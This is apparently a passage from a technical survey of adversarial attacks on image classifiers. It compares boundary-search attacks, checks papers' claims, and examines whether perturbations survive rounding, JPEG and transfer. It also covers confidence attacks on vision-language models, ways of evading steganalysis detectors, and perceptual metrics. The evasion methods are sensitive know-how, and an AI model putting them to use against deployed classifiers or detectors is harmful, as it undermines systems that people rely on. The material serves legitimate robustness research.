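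Other attacks, such as OPT and Sign-OPT, search for the direction $v$ that minimizes $g(v)$, the distance from the original image to the boundary in that direction, without estimating the normal vector. *GuidedRay* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier methods that both choose each new direction according to how the perturbation's size changes.

### Why the search follows a semicircle

SurFree and CGBA use the flat-boundary assumption differently. Let $s$ be the original image, $b$ the current boundary point and $p$ the nearest point on a flat boundary. The line from $s$ to $p$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and the line from $p$ to $b$ lies in the boundary, so they meet at a right angle:

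$$(p-s)\cdot(p-b)=0$$

Let $m$ be the midpoint between $s$ and $b$. Then $p-s=(p-m)+(m-s)$ and $p-b=(p-m)-(m-s)$, so the equation becomes

$$\|p-m\|_2^2-\|m-s\|_2^2=0$$

The nearest point is therefore as far from the midpoint as $s$ and $b$ are, so it lies on the sphere that has the segment from $s$ to $b$ as its diameter. Any plane through $s$ and $b$ cuts this sphere in a circle, and the attacker searches half of that circle.

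A point on the semicircle at an angle $\psi$ from the segment is $\|b-s\|_2\cos\psi$ away from the original image. The distance shrinks as the angle grows, so the attacker looks for the point where the label changes back. CGBA tries angles of 45, 67.5 and 78.75 degrees, and so on, until the classifier gives the correct label again, then narrows the angle by bisection. In the flat example it ends at 53.1 degrees, where the distance is 5 × cos 53.1° = 3.

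This makes the search less sensitive to errors in the estimated normal vector. CGBA uses the vector only to choose the plane, which also contains the direction from the original image to the boundary point. If the boundary is flat, an error within that plane makes no difference, because the semicircle still passes through the plane's nearest boundary point. An error that tilts the plane does matter. SurFree picks its planes at random instead of estimating a normal vector, which saves the sampling queries, but most of its planes offer only a small improvement.

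In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) measured an in-plane error of about 40 degrees on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using CGBA's usual setting of 30 queries for the first estimate. Reza and colleagues also tested the semicircle on its own by comparing a semicircular search with a straight search along the estimated normal vector, both starting from the same boundary point, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The semicircular search gave clearly smaller perturbations however many queries they spent on the estimate.

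### Curved boundaries and targeted attacks

Suppose the boundary in the slice is now the parabola $y = 3 + x^2/8$, with the misclassified region above it. The nearest point is still (0, 3), but the region narrows towards the original image. The current boundary point is (4, 5), at a distance of 6.40, and the normal vector there points up and to the left at 45 degrees. A line from the original image in that direction never meets the parabola, so GeoDA's move fails even with a perfect estimate of the normal.

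A semicircular search can't fail in this way. Its path starts at a boundary point and ends at the original image, so if it begins in the misclassified region, it must leave that region somewhere. Every point on the path is at least as close to the original image as the starting point. But the crossing it finds may not be the nearest one, and if the region is very narrow, the path can leave it almost at once and barely shrink the perturbation.

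Reza and colleagues designed a second version, CGBA-H, for such boundaries. It starts at half the angle from the current direction to the normal vector and keeps reducing the angle until it finds a misclassified point on the semicircle. It then bisects along the straight line from that point to the original image. The table gives the distance after one move in each example, assuming an exact normal vector and, for the first two attacks, a step or radius of 3.

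| Attack | Flat boundary, starting at 5.00 | Curved boundary, starting at 6.40 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.61 | 3.19 |
| Tangent Attack | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| GeoDA | 3.00 | misses the boundary |
| CGBA | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| CGBA-H | 3.35 | 3.01 |
| True minimum | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Real targeted attacks look more like the second column. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can end in any of 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack has to stay inside the region of a single class. Reza and colleagues plotted slices for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, and the targeted regions were narrow with strongly curved boundaries. Sun found the same difference in curvature in a larger test of 50 image pairs.

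Targeted attacks also start farther away. Bisection between the original and a random photograph of the target class gives a first boundary point about 85 units away on ImageNet, an average change of 56 grey levels per channel. Trying 50 photographs instead of one cut this distance by more than 30 units and took only about 110 extra queries, because the attacker tests each new photograph's direction with one query at the best distance so far and bisects only if that query succeeds.

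### Norm against number of queries in 2023

Reza and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, or 1,000 image pairs for targeted attacks. The table gives median L2 norms for a ResNet-50. AHA, the adaptive history-driven attack, draws random steps that favour directions suggested by its earlier queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untargeted* | | | | |
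| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 2.46 | 1.70 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| *Targeted* | | | | |
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 63.09 | 31.94 | 16.95 | 7.87 |
| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
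| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA's untargeted perturbation averaged about 4 grey levels per channel after 1,000 queries and 0.6 after 10,000. CGBA-H's targeted perturbation, which had to produce a specific wrong label, averaged 37 after 1,000 queries and 6 after 10,000, about ten times as large in both cases.

GeoDA found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries but larger ones at 10,000. Its flat approximation gives fast early progress, but errors in the normal vector or the limits of its reduced search space may hold it back later. CGBA, by contrast, was the worst method in targeted attacks at 1,000 queries and the second best at 20,000. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter from the original image as the perturbation shrinks. This fits the geometry, because a curved boundary bends away proportionally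 less over a shorter distance.

SurFree's developers argued that skipping the normal estimate would save queries overall. The ImageNet results suggest otherwise. SurFree and CGBA searched spaces of different sizes in the main comparison, but when both used the same dimension reduction on 100 images, CGBA still produced smaller perturbations after 10,000 queries (0.96 against 1.58).

The comparison with HopSkipJump and the Tangent Attack is less even, because Reza and colleagues give reduced search spaces for their own attacks and for GeoDA, SurFree and AHA, but not for these two. On CIFAR-10, where every attack searched the full space, CGBA's advantage was small. After 10,000 untargeted queries, the median perturbation size was 0.152 for CGBA and 0.161 for HopSkipJump on one classifier, and 0.131 and 0.148 on another. Much of the threefold gap on ImageNet may therefore come from searching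 fewer dimensions, and less of it from the semicircle.

White-box attacks find smaller perturbations than query attacks, especially on ImageNet. SuperDeepFool's median of 0.09 on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 is less than a sixth of CGBA's 0.59 after 20,000 queries, although the experiments used different images. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where CGBA reaches 0.115 on a wide residual network and SuperDeepFool reaches 0.09 on a similar one. The formula for the normal estimate would predict this difference, since the same number of queries gives a much better estimate in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions than in ImageNet's 150,528.

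### Faster starts: work from 2025

Recent attacks mostly try to save queries early on. Sun's Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack searches in the same plane as CGBA but models the boundary there as a circular arc. A rough semicircular search first finds a second boundary point. Infinitely many circles, each with a different curvature, pass through the two points. Sun derives the curve formed by the point on each circle nearest to the original image, and the attack searches along that curve. If one test query shows that the boundary is too flat for this to help, the attack returns to the semicircular search.

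In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, the method's mean L2 norm after 1,000 queries was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. The gain over CGBA-H is less than 2% and could be chance, given the small sample and the lack of error bars.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly. It moves the image the same distance in each direction and checks the labels, whereas other attacks may bisect along both. If only one direction changes the label, that direction is better (*ADBA*, earlier version, 2024). If both do or neither does, the attack must try another distance. With the trial distance set at the median of the estimated distribution of boundary distances, it separates two directions with four queries on average.

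ADBA is a fixed-budget L∞ attack, so its results shouldn't be listed in a table of median L2 norms. RayS, an earlier L∞ attack, turns the choice of direction into a discrete problem. This suits L∞ because, when the decision boundary is flat, the attack only has to choose the sign of each channel's change. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses ADBA, RayS and SurFree.

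Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, use the content of the target photograph before any boundary geometry. They argue that the normal vector is of little use while the two images are far apart, and that practical limits may allow only a few hundred to a few thousand queries. Their Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) works in three stages:

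- It finds the edges in the target photograph and moves all the other pixels towards the original image, so the outlines that help the classifier recognise the target stay in place.
- When this stops working, it does the same in small random patches, choosing areas where the two images still differ most.
- After about 600 queries on a ResNet-50, it hands the result to CGBA-H.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 norms for the ResNet-50.

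| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 52.1 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| CGBA-H | 58.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| TEA, then CGBA-H | 41.1 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

TEA's perturbation was 30% smaller than CGBA-H's after 1,000 queries, but only 4% smaller after 20,000. On a vision transformer, TEA's was slightly larger after 20,000 queries (4.96 against 4.64). A good starting point saves queries but has little effect on the final perturbation size. Even after 1,000 queries, TEA's median perturbation corresponds to an average change of 27 grey levels per channel. Swaminathan and Akgün describe the resulting images as perceptually closer to the original, but they measured only L2 distance.

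### Latent Geometric Chords: searching in an autoencoder

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that changing pixels one by one leaves unnatural fine-grained noise. Their attack, LGC, searches among the changes that an autoencoder can produce. The autoencoder's encoder $E$ compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder $G$ turns a latent vector back into an image.

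The attack encodes the original image $x_0$ as $z_s=E(x_0)$ and runs CGBA's loop on latent vectors. It adds noise to a latent boundary point, estimates a normal vector from the labels and searches along a semicircle between that point and $z_s$. A variant, LGC-H, uses CGBA-H's search rule.

Earlier latent attacks submitted the decoder's output directly. Decoders lose detail, so these images were blurred even before the attack changed anything. LGC instead takes the difference between two decoded images and adds it to the original:

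$$x = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

LGC then clips the result to the valid pixel range. Suppose a channel of the original image has a value of 120, the decoder reproduces it as 112, and the altered latent vector gives 115. A plain latent attack would submit 115, which differs from 120 mostly because of the decoder's error. LGC submits 120 + 115 − 112 = 123, so only the change of 3 remains. When Khine and colleagues removed this correction, the images became blurred and their colours shifted.

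Khine and colleagues also claim that the step doubles the number of dimensions the search can use, from the latent vector's $k$ to as many as $2k$. Their theorem gives $2k$ as an upper limit on the dimension of the set of all differences between two decoded images. But in an attack on a given image, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ varies, so the search still covers at most $k$ dimensions. The semicircle ensures that the latent distance never grows, but the pixel norm can still grow because the decoder isn't linear.

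The targeted version may also use more than labels. It encodes an adjusted photograph of the target class, and if the result isn't classified as the target, it runs up to 50 steps of Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, to reduce a cross-entropy loss. A label-only attacker can't get that loss or its gradients from the attacked model, and Khine and colleagues don't say which model they used to compute them.

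### Is the targeted perturbation six times smaller?

The claimed sixfold reduction on ResNet-50 holds against only one of the baselines. Khine and colleagues used 200 pairs of ImageNet images, and the table gives the mean L2 norms of the perturbations after 10,000 targeted queries.

| Attack | Mean L2 | Relative to LGC |
|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 77.9 | 6.1 times |
| Sign-OPT | 69.6 | 5.4 times |
| CGBA-H | 50.4 | 3.9 times |
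| HopSkipJump | 21.6 | 1.7 times |
| LGC | 12.8 | 1 |

CGBA is the version that Reza and colleagues recommend for untargeted attacks. Against the best baseline in the table, HopSkipJump, the reduction is 41%.

Some of the baselines also performed far worse here than in other papers. The next table compares the median L2 norms that three papers report for targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) after 10,000 queries.

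| Model and attack | Reza and colleagues | Swaminathan and Akgün | Khine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, HopSkipJump | 17.7 | 81.6 | 18.2 |
| ResNet-50, CGBA | 17.3 | 22.1 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-50, CGBA-H | 9.5 | 10.2 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-50, new attack | – | 8.8 (TEA) | 11.2 (LGC) |
| ViT, HopSkipJump | 15.1 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| ViT, CGBA | 10.1 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| ViT, CGBA-H | 8.8 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
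| ViT, new attack | – | 9.4 (TEA) | 5.6 (LGC) |

For CGBA-H on the ResNet-50, the first two papers report nearly the same median, while Khine and colleagues report one about five times as large. They give the same noise size, reduction factor and initial number of queries as Reza and colleagues, so those settings don't explain the difference. The trained weights may have differed. If the earlier figures are right, LGC's 11.2 is slightly worse than CGBA-H's result. The comparison by Swaminathan and Akgün has the same problem with HopSkipJump, which barely improved in it.

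The transformer gives a better test because all three papers report roughly similar results for CGBA and CGBA-H on it. Over 200 pairs of images, LGC's median perturbation was about a third smaller than either method's, which is a real advantage but much smaller than a factor of six.

In untargeted attacks, LGC helps mainly when queries are scarce. On the ResNet-50, its median was 4.5 after 1,000 queries, compared with the 6.0 that Reza and colleagues report for CGBA. After 2,500 queries both were at about 2.5, and after 10,000 LGC was at 1.8 and CGBA at 0.86. Khine and colleagues' own results show a similar crossover on the transformer, where CGBA's mean norm after 10,000 queries was 1.7 and LGC's was 3.1. They accept the larger norm as a small sacrifice for a better-looking change. The latent space may also explain LGC's larger norms, since the decoder may not be able to produce the smallest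 perturbation in pixels.

### Do the images meet the claimed visual scores?

Khine and colleagues also claim an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01 after 5,000 queries. SSIM measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS is a distance computed from a neural network's features and is 0 for identical images. For each test, the table gives the range of LGC's averages across the ordinary classifiers.

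| Test, after 5,000 queries | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, four classifiers | 0.992–0.996 | 0.010–0.019 |
| Places365, untargeted, two classifiers | 0.996 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, targeted, four classifiers | 0.906–0.967 | 0.058–0.144 |
| Places365, targeted, two classifiers | 0.933–0.938 | 0.108–0.116 |

Places365 is a collection of scene photographs. The SSIM claim holds for all the untargeted attacks but none of the targeted ones. No average LPIPS in the table is below 0.01. The claimed LPIPS below 0.01 appears only in a separate face recognition test, where LGC scored 0.0068 after 5,000 queries on 100 pairs of faces. In a gender classification test on 100 faces, it scored 0.0139.

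LGC scored better than the pixel-based attacks tested alongside it, in some cases even when its L2 norm was larger. On the transformer, after 10,000 untargeted queries, LGC's LPIPS was 0.010 and CGBA's was 0.019, although the norm of CGBA's perturbation was little more than half that of LGC's. Khine and colleagues describe LGC's images as indistinguishable to human observers, but they base this on computed scores and example pictures, and they report no test with human viewers.

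## Tests of whether very small perturbations still work after rounding, compression and transfer

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so their images lie almost on the decision boundary. To use such an image, an attacker has to save it as a file. A website may then compress the file, or it may reach a different network from the one used to create the image. Any of these steps can undo a perturbation that worked in the experiment.

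### The margin past the boundary

Suppose an attack has moved an image a distance $m$ past a flat boundary, into the region of the wrong class. A further change $r$ brings back the correct label if it moves the image back by more than $m$:

$$-\,r\cdot\hat w > m$$

Here $\hat w$ is the unit normal vector pointing towards the wrong class. If $m$ is zero, random noise restores the correct label about half the time, however weak the noise is.

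A small margin is enough to resist random noise. On a 224 × 224 image, noise averaging 0.29 grey levels per channel has an L2 norm of 0.44, but its component along the normal vector is typically about 0.001, so a margin of 0.003 would withstand nearly all of it.

A change that removes the perturbation is far more damaging because it restores the original image. Rounding can act in either way, depending on the perturbation's size.

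### Why plain rounding fails

SuperDeepFool's median perturbation on an ordinary ImageNet network has an L2 norm of 0.09, an average change of about 0.06 grey levels per channel value. An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels. Because the original image already consists of whole levels, rounding resets every value that has moved by less than half a level. If the perturbation were spread evenly, rounding would remove all of it. The file can hold a perturbation of this norm only if it changes no more than about 527 of the 150,528 channel values, by one level each.

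Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) say in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that researchers had largely ignored this problem. In 88% of the 25 papers on adversarial attacks they examined from two computer-vision conferences, the attacks produced fractional pixel values. They remark that simply checking whether an input consists of whole grey levels would block most of these attacks.

Bonnet and colleagues also calculated how rounding affects a random perturbation on a 299 × 299 image. When the perturbation averages well over one grey level, rounding acts like a little extra noise, with an average error of 0.29 levels. Below an average of about 0.28 levels, rounding shortens the perturbation, and it removes much smaller ones almost completely. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every channel by the same amount, so rounding removes a step below half a level entirely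 and increases a step between half a level and one level to a full level.

Their experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images. They report that plain rounding almost always turned an adversarial example back into a harmless image, and that it ruined all four attacks they tried on a ResNet-18. The table shows the average change, in grey levels, for four images that they attacked with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained version. "Adapted rounding" is their own method, which takes the label into account.

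| Image | Ordinary, plain rounding | Ordinary, adapted rounding | Adversarially trained, plain rounding | Adversarially trained, adapted rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23, fails | 0.32, works | 7.2, fails | 6.9, works |
| Baseball | 0.31, fails | 0.51, works | 9.8, fails | 9.7, works |
| Zebra | 0.33, fails | 0.42, works | 9.1, works | 8.8, works |
| School bus | 0.33, fails | 0.45, works | 12.1, fails | 11.8, works |

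Larger perturbations can also fail after rounding. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbations averaged 12 grey levels, so rounding hardly altered them. Yet three of these four images went back to their correct labels, probably because PGD had left them with almost no margin. On the ordinary network, rounding may also have erased much of the perturbation.

### Rounding with the label in mind

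Bonnet and colleagues let each channel round either up or down. Their method chooses the whole-number changes $e_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \left(e_j^2 + \lambda\, g_j\, e_j\right)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, $g_j$ is the gradient, with respect to channel $j$, of the correct class's lead over the wrong one, so the term favors changes that reduce this lead. The method searches for the smallest weight $\lambda$ at which the network still predicts the wrong class, running the network on each candidate. In the ImageNet tests, this took at most 18 extra predictions per image.

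For example, suppose the correct class leads by 3 in the four-channel classifier from the theory section, which has weights (4, −2, 2, 1). The perturbation then has to lower the score by at least 3.

| Version | Change, in grey levels | Fall in score | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | (−0.48, +0.24, −0.24, −0.12) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Rounded to the nearest level | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
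| Every channel rounded away from zero | (−1, +1, −1, −1) | 9 | 2 |
| Only the most useful channel changed | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 |

The method would select the perturbation in the last row. It is larger than the fractional minimum but half the size of one that changes every channel, and it leaves the image slightly past the boundary.

On the real networks, this method recovered nearly all the lost success. For the one-step attack on ResNet-18, the success rate at an average change of 0.4 grey levels was 10 percentage points higher than without rounding. The other attacks performed slightly worse than their fractional versions, and most of the differences between them disappeared. An attacker may therefore gain little from an elaborate search for the shortest perturbation if the result has to be a real image.

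Rounding works better as part of the search than as a final step. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of rounding with their boundary-following attack on ImageNet, using 100 gradients per image. Rounding only at the end gave perturbations with an average L2 norm of 1.43. Rounding after every step reduced this to 0.32, because later steps could correct the errors that rounding introduced. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for the rounding that followed reduced it to 0.28. All three versions fooled the network on every image.

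### The norm that a saved image needs

Zhang and colleagues also ran several attacks with and without the requirement for whole grey levels. The table gives average L2 norms for three of them, each limited to 100 gradients.

| Dataset and pixel values | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, fractional | 1.37 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, whole levels | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
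| CIFAR-10, fractional | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, whole levels | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| MNIST, fractional | 1.93 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| MNIST, whole levels | 1.94 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

With the best attack for each row, the requirement raises the norm by 75% on ImageNet, 17% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. The increase is largest on ImageNet because the perturbations there are spread so thinly. The best fractional perturbation averaged about 0.08 grey levels per channel on these 299 × 299 images, compared with about 12 on MNIST.

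In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) combined PGD with their rounding method and fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.2% of the 224 × 224 images it had classified correctly. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.32, or 0.21 grey levels per channel. That average is about three and a half times SuperDeepFool's median of 0.09, but the attacks, images and network weights differed, so rounding accounts for only part of the gap.

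Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) claim in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* that their improved rounding adds no distortion. That may be true of the attacks they started from, but it is unlikely to hold for every attack, given how much Zhang and colleagues' smallest ImageNet perturbations grew.

An attacker who has to save the image should therefore expect to need a perturbation with an L2 norm of roughly 0.3 on an ordinary ImageNet network, not 0.09. This is still far below 12.2, the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

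### JPEG compression and resizing

JPEG compression discards more detail than rounding does. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns.

Suppose the rounding step is 10 grey levels and a pattern's original strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps. A perturbation that shifts the strength by 0.06 then changes the stored value only about 0.6% of the time. Otherwise, the compressed original and the compressed adversarial image hold the same value. A shift of 8 levels changes the stored value about 80% of the time, so compression should disrupt small perturbations far more than large ones.

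*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct label after a small one-step perturbation but failed to after larger ones. The paper concludes that JPEG compression can't protect a classifier on its own. It also cites work by Kurakin and colleagues in which some perturbations survived being printed and photographed.

Stronger compression helps the defender only up to a point. In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), accuracy on adversarial images rose as the rounding steps grew, then fell when the steps became too large. Perturbations made of smooth patterns survive mild compression, and steps large enough to remove them also destroy detail that the classifier needs. The paper examined perturbations from DeepFool and four other attacks.

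Both papers are older than the attacks with the smallest norms, which should produce even more fragile images unless the attacker plans for compression. Bonnet and colleagues did so in 2022 by choosing among the values that a JPEG file can store rather than among whole grey levels. They say the resulting images also challenge defences that rely on JPEG.

Resizing also removes fine patterns. If a program halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, changes of (+4, −4, +4, −4) cancel completely, while changes of (+4, +4, +4, +4) keep their full strength. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) exploits this by combining a fine perturbation with a smooth one. The fine part is meant to dominate at first and mask the smooth part, which should take effect once compression or resizing has filtered out the fine part. Compressing or resizing an image as a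 defence could therefore trigger the error it was supposed to prevent.

### Why attacks meant to transfer use larger budgets

A transfer attack computes a perturbation from one network's decision boundary, but the perturbation has to cross another network's boundary. Suppose networks A and B both have flat boundaries at a distance $D$ from an image, and the angle between their normal vectors has a cosine of $c$. The smallest perturbation for A moves the image only $cD$ towards B's boundary, so it has to be $1/c$ times as long to fool B. With a cosine of 0.1, a norm of 0.09 would have to grow to 0.9. The perturbation would have to be longer still if B's boundary were farther away or curved away from the image.

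The attacker can't calculate $c$ without access to B, and can't tell when the perturbation is long enough without querying B. In practice, the attacker therefore chooses a large budget and uses all of it. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm about 136 times SuperDeepFool's 0.09, and 16/255 allows twice that.

The budgets of 8 and 16 grey levels are conventions from earlier papers, and no calculation shows that transfer begins to work at either size. A transfer attacker has reason to use the largest conventional budget, because a longer perturbation is more likely to cross an unfamiliar model's decision boundary. Only tests with viewers can show whether people notice changes of this size.

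Even changing pixel values by up to 8/255 doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will transfer. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was fooled much less often by perturbations made on an independently trained copy than by those made on the network itself.

Some recent attacks try to improve transfer without allowing larger perturbations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Decision Boundary Adaptation*, found that perturbations transfer better when the attacker's own model has flatter curvature. They flatten the curvature by adjusting that model's parameters, and report that this improved every attack they tested. Smooth perturbations also transfer well, especially to adversarially trained models, according to *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples*.

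### A test at 8/255 on saved images

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues attacked four models that answer written questions about pictures. Some systems accept such an answer only if the model's confidence in it is high. The attack left the answers unchanged but lowered the model's confidence in correct ones and raised it in wrong ones. It used perturbations of 8/255 and full access to the models, and it still worked after the images were saved.

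To keep the answer fixed, the search required each word or word fragment of the answer to stay ahead of its closest competitor by a set margin. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then saved the image in 8-bit form, generated the answer again and rejected the image if anything in the answer had changed. This check excluded at most 1.3% of the questions in any test.

They judged each confidence score by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing. They tested seven ways of getting a confidence score from each of four models on three sets of questions, or 84 combinations in all.

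| Condition | Chance that the correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|
| Original images, median of seven methods | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Attacker knows which answers are correct, median of seven methods | 0.09 or lower |
| Attacker doesn't know, two methods | 0.26 to 0.46 |

Each range covers the 12 pairings of a model with a question set. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the score fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations. One type of confidence check had its threshold set to accept 10% of wrong answers on ordinary images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

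A separate, independently trained model judged the answers. Its scores stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to it, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and collapsed when the attacker had its gradients. The 8/255 budget was therefore ample for a white-box attack on a saved image but much less effective when the attack had to transfer from another model.

### Detecting perturbations that people may not see

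Even a tiny perturbation can leave statistical traces. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet and colleagues looked for these traces with SRNet, a neural network designed to detect messages hidden in images. They trained it on 15,651 pairs of original and adversarial images, using only the one-step attack, and set it to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images.

SRNet detected 93.5% of the one-step attack's images, whose perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.12. It detected almost the same share of PGD's images, 93.3%, although their perturbations were about 70% smaller, with an average norm of 0.33.

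Bonnet and colleagues then tried to evade SRNet with methods for hiding messages. These methods give higher scores to changes that a detector would find more easily. One of them, MiPod, divides the square of the change by an estimate of the natural variance around that pixel. A change of 2 grey levels scores 4 in a smooth area where the variance is 1, but only 0.25 in a textured area where it is 16. HILL also favours textured areas. GINA adds a preference for changes in the same direction as those already made to nearby pixels and other colour channels.

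The table gives their results on EfficientNet-b0, an ImageNet classifier. In every row except the first, each channel had four possible whole-number changes instead of two.

| Rounding method after PGD | Average L2 | Fools the classifier | SRNet detects | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding method | 0.33 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 0.41 | 88.8% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPod | 0.45 | 88.2% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
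| GINA | 0.91 | 88.2% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

GINA's perturbations had almost three times the norm of the plain ones, yet SRNet detected far fewer of them. An attacker worried about automatic detection may therefore prefer a larger norm. SRNet had not been trained on any of these hiding methods, and retraining it might restore its detection rate, but Bonnet and colleagues leave that to future work.

Mu, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a newer defence in *Small-Perturbation Adversarial Example Detection via Proactive Decision Boundary Bending*. They train the classifier so that its decision boundary bends in a recognisable way. Their detector then uses projections to measure whether the boundary near an incoming image is concave or convex, and uses the result to classify the image as adversarial or not. This should suit minimum-norm examples, because their very small perturbations leave them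 right beside the boundary.

Mu and colleagues claim state-of-the-art detection of small-perturbation examples and high performance on larger ones. The claim would be more convincing if the defence held against attackers who know how it works. Bonnet and colleagues say that most papers proposing a defence don't test it seriously, and their GINA results show how far detection can fall once an attacker adapts. An attacker adapting to Mu and colleagues' defence could look for a misclassified image near a part of the boundary that curves as it does around ordinary images, or move further past the boundary, though that would make the perturbation's norm larger.

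## Computed measures of visual difference

Two perturbations with the same norm can look very different. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky may disappear in grass, but its norm is the same in both places because it depends only on the perturbation. Researchers have therefore borrowed measures from image processing and colour science that compare the original image with the perturbed one. Some report these measures alongside a norm, and others build attacks that minimise them.

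### SSIM: comparing small patches

SSIM, which dates from 2004, slides a small window over both images and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. For a patch $x$ of the original and the matching patch $y$ of the altered image, the score is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when both patches are bright and dark in the same places. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, keep the fractions stable in dark or smooth patches. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

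The second fraction accounts for texture masking, the tendency of existing detail to hide added noise. Suppose an attack moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ grey levels in a pattern unrelated to the image. The covariance stays equal to the original variance, but the variance of the altered patch rises by $\varepsilon^2$. The table gives the resulting scores for a perfectly smooth patch and for a textured one with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels.

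| Change per pixel, in grey levels | Smooth patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

If the attack instead brightens every pixel by 8 levels, the patterns still match and only the first fraction changes, so the score is 0.998 for a patch with a mean of 128. The uniform shift and the 8-level noise have the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

Programs often compute SSIM on a greyscale version of the image, which hides changes that affect colour but not brightness.

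### LPIPS and DISTS: comparing network features

LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Run both images through an image classifier, such as the early network AlexNet, and record the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At each location in each layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1.
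3. Divide by the square root of the number of locations in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list per image and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

For example, suppose a layer has two outputs at each location, and at one location they change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would add nothing to the distance, because both scale to (0.6, 0.8).

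The original LPIPS also weights the features to fit a set of human judgements, and it sums squared differences without taking the square root. Scores from the two versions are therefore on different scales.

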